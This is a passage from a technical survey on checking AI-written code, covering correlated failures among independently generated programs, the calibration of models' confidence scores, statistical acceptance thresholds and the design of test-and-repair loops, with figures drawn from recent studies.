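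The benefit was clearer when Wei and colleagues used the score to accept or reject programs. They set the threshold so that the check accepted 5% of incorrect programs. It then accepted 40% of correct programs with Qwen3-8B alone and 72% with the mixture. When the check accepts a program, the odds that the program is correct therefore rise by a factor of about 14 with the mixture, compared with 8 with Qwen3-8B alone. Even with the mixture, the check rejects more than a quarter of correct programs, so it is better suited to deciding which programs need further work than to discarding them.

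In a system by Wei and colleagues, two smaller models attempt each problem first, and a large model takes over only when their programs disagree too much or fail the public tests. With Qwen3-Coder-485B as the large model, the system solved 86.1% of the problems, compared with 87.7% for the best method that used the large model throughout, and needed 65% less computation. *CodeChemist*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), handles cases where a model's programs in a less common language such as Lua disagree. It has the model write the program several times in a language the model knows better, and takes the majority's outputs as the expected answers.

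### How independent are independently written programs?

Engineers had similar hopes for *N-version programming*, an idea from the 1970s in which several teams write the same program separately, all versions run together, and the system uses the majority's output. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

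*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

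Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with its original specification in 2026 (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 versions, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on the million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty versions written in different languages, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

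The most common fault was a mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but these versions output that they don't. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

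Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three versions and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on less than one of the million inputs. Most of the improvement came from outvoting a few very bad versions, the worst of which failed 10,469 times on its own.

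In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) examined how often generated programs fail the same tests, using 224 contest problems and programs by twelve models in five languages. Some overlap is expected by chance. If two programs each fail 4 of 10 tests at random, they share 4 × 4 / 10 = 1.6 failures on average. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce, and on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, 72% did.

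Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Using a different programming language helped a little, and rewording the prompt helped hardly at all. No pair of models beat the best single model. Even programs that failed different tests often had the same fault. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed because they relied on a grid's dimensions and ignored how its values were arranged.

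Models also make the same mistakes outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with usually 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

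It is unclear whether better models will share fewer faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree with each other more often when they are wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but they did not test the largest models. A team can check its own models by running them on past tasks with known correct outputs and counting how often two of them fail on the same input.

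## How far can a model's confidence in its own code be trusted?

Comparing programs requires generating and running several for each task. It would take less compute to generate one program and give it a confidence score, such as an 80% chance of being right. A team could then spend most of its time on the programs with low scores. This works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the programs with a score of 80% are right, and the same holds at every other level.

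### Where the number comes from

A language model writes code in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, a number or an operator. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, so every token in a finished program has a probability. Suppose a model writes the online shop's shipping function in 20 tokens, with a probability of 0.55 for the ">" and 0.99 for each of the others. The average is 0.97, the minimum is 0.55, and the product, which is the probability of the whole sequence, is 0.45. The one doubtful token barely lowers the average, while the product shrinks as programs get longer, whether or not they are correct.

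All three numbers measure how predictable the text is to the model, not whether the program works. If the model takes "over 50 euros" literally, it may give ">" a probability of 0.99 as well.

Another way to measure confidence is to give the model the task and its own code and prompt it for a percentage. Alternatively, the prompt can require a "true" or "false" answer to whether the code is right. Software then divides the probability the model assigned to "true" by the total for "true" and "false", leaving out other words. If "true" gets 0.6 and "false" gets 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

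### Measuring calibration

Perfect calibration would have to hold at every possible level of confidence, and no finite sample can establish that, as *Beyond Confidence* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore use summary measures. For the *expected calibration error*, they sort programs into groups by confidence, usually ten. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right programs, then average the gaps, weighted by group size:

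ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) · |share rightₖ − average confidenceₖ|.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no groups. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the confidence in a program and o is 1 if the program is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. But a low score is easy to get when nearly all programs are right, or nearly all are wrong, so the *skill score* compares it with a lazy forecast that gives every program the overall share of right ones, r:

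skill = 1 − Brier / [r(1 − r)].

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the lazy forecast has a skill of 0, and any forecast worse than the lazy one has a negative skill.

Suppose a model gives 50 programs a confidence of 0.9, and 35 of them are right. It gives another 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 25 are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, and both groups are the same size, so the calibration error is 0.15. The Brier score is

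(35 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 25 × 0.4² + 25 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.255.

Of the 100 programs, 60 are correct, so the lazy forecast of 0.6 for every program scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the skill is 1 − 0.255/0.24, or about −0.06. Replacing the confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 with the actual shares of correct programs, 0.7 and 0.5, lowers the calibration error to 0 and raises the skill to about +0.04.

The gain is small because confidence was similar for correct and incorrect programs. The AUC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen correct program has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half.

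| Confidence given | Calibration error | Brier score | Skill | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.255 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.230 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 for every program | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |

Rescaling leaves the AUC unchanged because it doesn't alter the order of the programs. The last row is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which program to check first. This matters more as models improve. If a model gets 95% of its programs right, it can assign 95% confidence to every program and be perfectly calibrated, but those scores won't help a team find the 5% that are wrong.

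### Confident and wrong

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all now outdated, on writing functions, completing single lines and repairing bugs. The calibration error ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, depending on the task and the source of the confidence score. Completed lines with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time.

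One such line belonged to a function that deletes all scheduled jobs, or only those with a given tag if the caller names one. GPT-3.5 gave an average probability of 91% to its line, which keeps every job whose tag differs from the given one. If the caller names no tag, the line removes only the untagged jobs, though it should presumably delete them all.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stronger tests, the average token probability was 0.962 for CodeLlama's passing programs and 0.956 for its failing ones. For one task, a correct program that compared every pair of elements in a list had about the same average probability as an incorrect one that compared only neighbours.

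Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 17 scores computed from the output and six computed before the model wrote anything. None had an AUC above 0.70, and the best score differed from model to model. Scores that compared several generated programs did no better, although methods that run the programs and compare their behaviour have reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84 on contest problems with other models.

They then simulated a team that accepts only the programs a model is most certain about. On MBPP+, which strengthens MBPP in the same way, CodeLlama's pass rate rose from 46% overall to 66% among its most confident tenth of programs, while OpenCoder's stayed at 71%. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely heavily on software libraries, selecting by confidence lowered the pass rate for two of the models. CodeLlama had solved 6.5% of the tasks and Qwen2.5-Coder 8.2%, but no program in either model's most confident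 tenth passed.

Training a model to follow instructions can also raise its confidence without making that confidence a better guide to whether its code is correct. OpenCoder's failing programs on MBPP+ had an average token probability of 0.87 before this training and 0.92 after, while the AUC stayed close to 0.5, which is chance level.

These are small models, and the leading reasoning models of late 2026 may behave differently. Token probabilities may be even less useful for them. A reasoning model works out its solution in text before it writes the program, so most of the code, including any mistake, follows from that text. Some providers also withhold the probabilities.

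*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) did examine models that were at the frontier in early 2026, using a different notion of calibration. A model that writes both programs and tests provides two estimates of whether a given program is right: the share of the model's programs that behave the same way, and the share of the model's tests that the program passes. If seven of ten programs behave the same way and the program passes nine of ten tests, the estimates are 0.7 and 0.9. The two would be equal in a "code-test calibrated" model, but they differed in the experiments. A team that uses only one estimate therefore can't assume that the other would have led to the same decision.

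### Rescaling with past results

If a model is consistently overconfident, a team can correct its numbers using programs whose results it already knows. The usual method, *Platt scaling*, fits an S-shaped curve:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

where s is the original confidence, q is the corrected one, and a and b are chosen to fit the known results. In the example with 100 programs, a = 2.82 and b = −1.69 turn 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.5. A new program with a confidence of 0.75 gets 0.60.

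In experiments by Spiess and colleagues, Platt scaling reduced the average calibration error from 0.32 to 0.03, but much of that improvement is misleading. If the original confidence is unrelated to correctness, the best-fitting curve is flat and gives every program the same score, equal to the overall share of correct programs, as in the last row of the table. The calibration error is then low even though the scores can't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Spiess and colleagues call this *bucket collapse* because all programs end up in one group.

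CodeLlama's results on BigCodeBench are an extreme case. Rathnasuriya and Yang report that rescaling the average token probability improved the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061, but the skill after rescaling was only 0.001. The model solved so few tasks that giving every program a confidence of 6.6% would have scored just as well.

The curve also depends on the tasks it was fitted to. If programs with a confidence of 0.9 are right 70% of the time on last year's tasks and 40% of the time on this year's harder ones, the old curve will still turn 0.9 into 0.7. Spiess and colleagues tested curves on tasks other than the ones they were fitted to. Between two sets of function-writing tasks, average skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. When they applied a curve fitted to line completion to function writing, skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28, far worse than no forecast at all. They also found that rescaling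 could need more than 64 labelled results before it helped, and that hundreds were better.

A team can also use past results by showing them to the model. Spiess and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, told it which had been right, and asked it to judge a new one. Random examples did not help, but similar ones, followed by rescaling, raised the skill from 0 to 0.15. For comparison, the German weather service regards 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and the website FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its predictions of World Cup football matches.

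### Confidence in edits and single lines

Most agents edit existing code, and most of the tokens in an edit copy what was there or follow from it. Averaging the probabilities of all the tokens hides the few decisions that matter. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures confidence by the lowest token probability in the edit. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on fixing bugs, fixing security weaknesses and carrying out reviewers' requests.

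For the bug fixes, an edit counted as right if it matched the human fix exactly. Rescaling the average probability caused bucket collapse for five of the 14 models. Rescaling the lowest probability never did, and its calibration error afterward was 0.04 to 0.07. Combining the Brier scores with each model's share of exact matches gives a respectable skill of roughly 0.06 to 0.32. For the security fixes, an edit counted as right if it passed a static analysis tool (a program that scans code for known weaknesses without running it), and the skill was close to zero.

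Reviewers' requests were harder to calibrate, with errors of up to 0.21, probably because people ask for many different things. Lin and colleagues propose *local* Platt scaling for these requests, which groups similar tasks and fits a separate curve to each group. A new edit gets the curve of the group it most resembles. If it resembles none of them, it either gets the shared curve or keeps its original confidence score. For CodeLlama-70B, local scaling reduced the error from 0.21 to 0.10.

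That improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Lin and colleagues report the grouping settings that gave the best results on the test data. A team with new kinds of requests would have to find its own settings. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, finding them took 20–40% of the new tasks, or 180 to 360 edits with known results.

Corrected confidence scores also have an upper limit. When CodeLlama-70B fixed bugs, the highest usable threshold for its confidence was 0.73, compared with 0.44 for the methods that average over all tokens. A team that accepted only fixes with at least a 90% chance of matching the human fix would have accepted none.

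A reviewer with a long change to read would benefit more from knowing which lines are doubtful. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tried to estimate this. They had GPT-4o write 1,775 functions, then ran the functions against hidden tests. For each function that failed, two stronger models looked for the smallest repair that would pass. The study labeled the lines changed by the repair as wrong and the rest as right. In one function, the repair only had to change a single ">=".

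They compared several ways of predicting which lines the repair would change. One was a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations as it reads the code. The model reading the code can be much smaller than the one that wrote it. The table gives the skill for single lines after Platt scaling.

| Source of the confidence | Skill |
|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.03 |
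| How often the line recurs when GPT-4o writes the function again | 0.13 |
| Percentage stated by GPT-4o for each line | 0.17 |
| Probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.19 |
| Probe on a model with 7 billion parameters | 0.22 |

These figures combine four benchmarks. GPT-4o solved 85% of the tasks in the easiest and 24% of those in the hardest, which consists of functions from popular GitHub projects. A probe that only detected which benchmark a line came from would therefore show some skill. When Gros and Devanbu trained the probes on the other three benchmarks and tested them on the GitHub functions, the best skill was 0.08, even after rescaling with results from those functions.

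Better confidence estimates would be useful. In an earlier experiment that Spiess and colleagues cite, highlighting the tokens that needed editing helped programmers, and it helped more than highlighting the tokens with low probability.

### Confidence that code is secure

Ordinary tests rarely reveal security flaws, so teams might be especially tempted to rely on a model's own judgement about them. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) gave three models 100 Python tasks, each designed to invite a particular flaw. The models wrote 36,000 programs and stated how confident they were that each was secure. A program counted as secure if it passed its functional tests and withstood the benchmark's attacks.

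| Model | Secure | Calibration error | Insecure, but rated at least 80% secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 0.46 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 0.25 | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 0.41 | 38% |

The last column gives the share of all programs that were insecure and had a confidence of at least 0.8. For GPT-4o-mini this is about 33%, which Siddiq and colleagues wrongly describe as the share of highly rated programs that were insecure. Only 14% of all programs were secure. Even if all of those had been rated highly, about 71% of the highly rated programs would have been insecure. The same calculation gives at least 51% for Gemini and 86% for Qwen.

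The comparison is somewhat unfair because the prompt told the models to assume that the code passed its functional tests, while the scoring counted every broken program as insecure. When Siddiq and colleagues left out the broken programs, the calibration errors fell to 0.29, 0.15 and 0.29. The models were still overconfident, but a good part of the original error came from code that did not work. Running the functional tests first and asking about security afterwards takes little extra work, though it meant discarding between 46% and 86% of the programs.

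Other sources of confidence were no more useful. Token probabilities had a calibration error of about 0.8. Asking GPT-4o-mini to list possible flaws before giving a number brought the error down to about 0.07 at high temperatures, but at the highest temperature the Brier score was 0.12, worse than the 0.107 that a forecast of 12% for every program would have scored. A fourth method, "sampling-based consistency", had an error of almost exactly zero. It defines confidence as the share of 20 programs that pass the security check, so it can't be used when the results of that check are unknown.

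In a second experiment, the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in real multi-file projects. Of GPT-4o-mini's repairs, 16% were secure and 83% were insecure with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, so nearly every failed repair came with high confidence. Many repairs failed because the project no longer built, but among those that did build, the calibration error was still about 0.5 for all three models.

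### Abstaining with a guarantee

A team can also accept a program only if the model's confidence score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the team abstains and sends the program to a person or a more resource-intensive check. Statistical methods can then limit the errors, even if the score is badly calibrated. If the score is a poor guide to correctness, the method accepts few programs or none.

*Selective generation* limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) describes an algorithm that scores each program, giving equal weight to the model's own confidence and to the share of generated tests the program passes. To accept as many programs as possible, the algorithm searches for the lowest score threshold that keeps the false discovery rate under a chosen limit. If no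 threshold meets the limit, it returns the one with the lowest rate it can guarantee.

The simplest guarantee of this kind uses the formula for random testing. If a team fixes a threshold, collects 59 past programs that score above it and finds that all of them are right, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of programs above the threshold are wrong, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one of the past programs is wrong, the team needs 93 programs for the same confidence. If it tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most convenient, it has 20 chances to accept a bad threshold by luck. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the thresholds raises the requirement from 59 programs to 117.

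*Conformal prediction* can provide a different guarantee, a limit on the false-accept rate. The team collects 99 past programs known to be wrong, ranks them by score, and accepts a new program only if it scores higher than the fifth-highest of them. If the new program is wrong and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is accepted only if it places in the top five, so the probability of accepting it is 5%.

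Both methods assume that the new programs are like the old ones, as if all of them had been drawn in random order from the same pool. Selective generation also depends on the share of correct programs staying the same. If that share falls, a larger share of the accepted programs will be wrong, as with a test suite. The conformal guarantee still holds in that case, provided that the wrong programs score as they did before, but it does not cover the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

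A new model version or a new kind of task can break the assumption. An agent that retries until its score clears the threshold certainly breaks it. If each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of acceptance and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will be accepted about 40% of the time. The guarantees are also averages. A team with a 5% rate of wrong acceptances overall may have a rate of 1% for changes to button labels and 20% for changes to payments, unless it calibrates the two separately.

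### Right according to whom?

All of these numbers depend on how researchers decide which programs are right. In the study by Lin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B's security fixes were right 9.7% of the time if they had to match the human fix exactly, 31.2% if they only had to bring the code closer to it, and 72.9% if they had to satisfy the static analysis tool. A calibrated confidence of 0.7 would mean a 70% chance of being right under whichever definition was used.

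Most studies count a program as right if it passes its tests, so a calibrated confidence is the probability of passing. If q is that probability, α the false-accept rate of the tests and β their false-alarm rate, the probability that the program really is right is

(q − α) / (1 − α − β).

With α at 20% and β at 5%, the two errors cancel at q = 0.8, so a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of being right. But a confidence of 0.5 corresponds to a 40% chance, and a confidence of 0.3 to only 13%.

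Tests can raise false alarms. In the line-completion experiment of Spiess and colleagues, GPT-3.5 sometimes reproduced the original line exactly, and 6.89% of those completions still failed because some tests depended on the network or on the order in which they ran. Rescaling the model's confidence to match such results counts some correct code as wrong.

The formula also assumes that the tests miss the same share of wrong programs at every level of confidence. That is unlikely when a model writes both the code and the tests. If it misreads the task the same way in both, the wrong program passes the tests, and confidence perfectly calibrated to the test results would be 100%.

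## How do generate-test-repair loops work, and when do they stop helping?

A failed test shows that a program is wrong, and the failure report often contains a clue to the cause. In a *repair loop*, software passes that report to the model, the model writes a new version, and the tests run again. Coding agents do this routinely. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 8.8 test runs per task across 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks.

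### One fault, two repairs

A loop needs a task, a model, a check such as a test suite, and a limit on the number of repairs. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a program for the task.
2. Software runs the check. If the program passes, the loop stops and returns it.
3. If the model has used up its repairs, the loop stops and reports a failure.
4. Otherwise, the model receives the task, its latest program and the failure report, and writes a new version. The loop then goes back to step 2.

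Without a limit, the loop could run forever, for example if each repair brings back the fault the previous one removed. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues point out in *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) that developers of such tools usually allow a small fixed number of repairs, often three or five, and rarely give evidence for the choice.

Suppose the shop manager has confirmed that orders of 50 euros or more ship free, and the website passes the order total to the shipping function as text. Three tests check that the fee is 0 for "60.00", 5 for "40.00" and 0 for "50.00".

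| Version | Condition for free shipping | Failure report |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | `total > 50` | Python cannot compare text with a number |
| First repair | `float(total) > 50` | for "50.00", expected 0 but got 5 |
| Second repair | `float(total) >= 50` | none |

The wrong ">" was in the first version, but that version crashed before the comparison produced a result, so the first report didn't show the error. Without the third test, the loop would have stopped after the first repair and returned the faulty program. Each further attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass the tests.

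### Repairing or starting again

Instead of repairing a failed program, the model can discard it and write a fresh one from the original task. If each fresh program passes with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k programs passes with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each fresh program has a 30% chance of succeeding (p = 0.3), at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time. A loop that reached 75% in five attempts would do worse than five fresh attempts without feedback, even though 75% looks like a great improvement on 30%.

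Repairs also tend to cost more, because the model has to read the failed program and the report. Suppose a repair succeeds with probability r and costs c times as much as a fresh program. The same budget buys c fresh programs, so repair pays only if

r > 1 − (1 − p)^c.

For small p, the right-hand side is about cp, and the condition becomes r/c > p, so the failure report has to raise the chance of success per unit of cost above p. If p is 0.3 and a repair costs 1.5 times as much as a fresh program, the repair has to succeed more than 41% of the time. The relevant p is for tasks where the first attempt failed. Those tasks tend to be harder, so p is lower than the average over all tasks.

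Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing failed programs with generating fresh ones in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, which are all long outdated. On a set of interview and contest problems, GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failed one once. It succeeded 1.05 times as often as with 20 fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it succeeded 0.97 times as often as with the same total number of fresh programs. Ten initial programs are more likely than two to include one that is nearly right.

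The advantage of repair appears to grow with the model's ability. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) compared up to four repairs with five fresh programs on HumanEval. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 76.8% of the problems with repair and 79.9% with fresh programs. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with fresh programs, a difference of four problems, while Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way. The two methods differed in temperature as well as feedback.

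In Arimbur's test of Llama 3.3 70B, repair used 112,000 tokens and writing fresh programs used 231,000, but the two methods had different stopping rules. The repair loop stopped at the first program that passed, while the other method apparently always wrote all five programs for each problem, at about 280 tokens each. If the first fresh program had solved 136 of the 164 problems, as the first program did in the repair run, stopping at the first success would have required at most 276 programs, or about 78,000 tokens. On that estimate, repair used more tokens, though it solved slightly more problems, so the test doesn't support Arimbur's conclusion that repair always uses fewer.

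Small models can do better by starting afresh than by repairing a failed program. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on MBPP+. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt, 68.8% after repairs, and 74.9% when each retry started afresh. Verma attributes this difference to *anchoring*. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33–68% of the retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% when the program was left out.

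Anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is better. For a model that had solved 20% of the tasks at first, adding the failed program and only a notice that it was wrong reduced performance by 13.8 points relative to starting afresh, compared with 1.9 points for a model that had solved 71%. Verma tested six configurations of small models, so the trend may not hold for frontier models, but it is consistent with Arimbur's results.

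### Why the gains shrink

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe the falling benefit of further repairs with an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt).

Here E(t) is a normalised measure of how much attempt t contributes by itself, E₀ is the success rate of the first attempt, and λ is the decay rate. Effectiveness halves every ln 2 / λ attempts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, λ was 1.33, so the half-life was about half an attempt. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46 and the half-life was 1.5 attempts, so about a quarter of the initial effectiveness remained after three attempts.

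The curve fitted 13 of the 18 models very well, but most of the models were small and all are now old. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 93.9% of HumanEval on the first attempt and the rest soon after, which left too few data points to fit a curve.

Each retry would tend to solve a smaller share of the remaining tasks even if every attempt were equally good, because the easy tasks drop out first. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of a set and a 10% chance in the other half, and always starts afresh. Its first attempt solves 50% of the tasks, its second solves 18% of those that remain, and its third 11%. Verma's results fit this explanation, since the gains came mostly in the first two retries and had almost vanished by the seventh, whether or not the model saw its earlier attempts.

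Adnan and Kuhn propose deleting the conversation once effectiveness falls below a chosen level and giving the model only the original task. They report that a well-timed fresh start can make the loop effective again. It keeps the model from anchoring on the earlier conversation, but it doesn't reduce the difficulty of the task itself.

In newer measurements, most of the benefit comes from the first few repairs. Across the seven models Arimbur tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, four repairs raised the share of solved problems by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on MBPP, and the first two produced 76–95% of that gain.

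Kiecker and colleagues tested existing tools for writing code, writing tests and translating programs between languages, and allowed ten repairs. They ran each tool with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o mini. The table shows the average percentage increase in completed tasks from each repair. For example, a rise from 40 completed tasks to 44 is a 10% increase.

| Tool | 1st repair | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
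|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model calls, writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

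The first three or four repairs gave most of the gain with every tool. The three models started at different levels but improved in a similar pattern when they used the same tool. Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the design of the loop affects the value of further repairs more than the choice of model does. They tested only low-cost models, mostly with a single run each, and they expect stronger models to need fewer attempts.

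The last two rows come from the same tool on the same tasks. When the first prompt left out the tests, the first repair increased the number of completed tasks almost tenfold. The tests probably contained details that the description lacked, such as the function's expected name. The failure report gave the model these missing details, which it would have had to guess if it had started afresh without the report.

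### What a useful failure report contains

Some errors are much easier to repair than others. On HumanEval, the models in Arimbur's study eventually fixed about 77% of the programs that failed because of an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result. Python's report of an undefined name includes the name and the line, while a wrong result doesn't show where the error is. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a model may make naming mistakes on easy tasks and logic errors on hard ones.

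Researchers have used placebo controls, as in medicine, to find out which part of a failure report helps. Besides fresh starts, Verma tried three kinds of retry. The first gave the model the failed program and told it only that the program was wrong, the second added the failing input with the expected and actual outputs, and the third also told the model to diagnose the fault before rewriting.

| What the model saw | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
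|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and bare notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with diagnosis first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Adding the test output gained between 0 and 2.6 points over the bare notice alone, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Diagnosis made the new versions less like the old ones, but at 7 billion parameters it used 2.5 times as many output tokens as starting afresh and gained only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

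*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) found a clearer benefit from test results. It used three even smaller models and 290 cases in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the public tests. Each method then had four attempts to produce a program that passed both the public tests and a hidden set. Starting fresh solved 26 cases. Showing the model the failed program solved 8 cases on its own, 11 with generic advice added, and 26 with facts from the failed test run added.

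The facts therefore seem to have only offset the harm of showing the failed program. The difference between facts and generic advice was statistically significant, but it reversed in a small separate sample. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites the study as evidence that feedback works by supplying a counterexample. That reading fits the main result, but the evidence comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

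More capable models can make better use of an error report. One of Arimbur's experiments compared a prompt that only gave the error and asked for a correction with one that told the model to work out what the error meant, find its cause and then fix it. After two repairs, the first prompt had raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate by 6.7 percentage points and the second by 12.2. For the 8B model, the gains were 9.8 and 11.6 points. The runs started from slightly different success rates, which may account for part of the difference.

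The quality of the diagnosis matters too. When Olausson and colleagues replaced GPT-4's explanations of its faults with explanations by human programmers, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Later systems try to automate some of this diagnosis. In FLARE, described by Chen and colleagues, a small model estimates how suspicious each line is to guide the model making the repair.

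### Stronger agents and longer runs

The experiments with ten repairs used short, self-contained tasks. Lin, Zhu and colleagues tested commercial agents on bugs in real projects. They gave Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, with and without permission to run tests. Forbidding test runs lowered the share of solved tasks by only 1.25 percentage points, averaged over both agents. It also cut Claude Code's token use by more than half, but reduced Codex's only slightly.

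With 100 tasks in each comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points. When the researchers blocked the test commands in software instead of only forbidding them, Claude Code solved 63 of 100 tasks, compared with 67 when it could run tests. The tasks are also well-known public bugs, and a model that memorized a fix in training has less need to test it.

Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed attempts, depending on the agent and benchmark, had passed the agent's own checks. The figure was 11% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker open model, which usually failed because it couldn't write a program that passed its own check. The commercial agents had usually passed their own checks and stopped, so allowing more repairs would not have helped. They needed better tests, although some of SWE-bench's official tests are too strict.

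On some tasks, the third repair helps more than the second. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) covers software packages that fail to build after a move to a different type of processor. In the x86-to-ARM direction, three rounds of feedback improved GPT-5's success rate by 26%, and the third round contributed more than the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve. A build often stops at its first serious error, so a package with three errors may need three rounds to reveal them all. A limit on repair rounds that suits short functions may therefore be too low for fixing builds.

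Longer runs aren't always more successful, however. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study by Bai and colleagues of eight frontier models on SWE-bench Verified, in which accuracy was highest at intermediate token budgets. The same task could take 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another. An agent that is stuck uses more tokens, so these figures don't prove that stopping it earlier would have improved the result. They do suggest that a long run is a reason to check what the agent is doing.

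### A compiler built against tests

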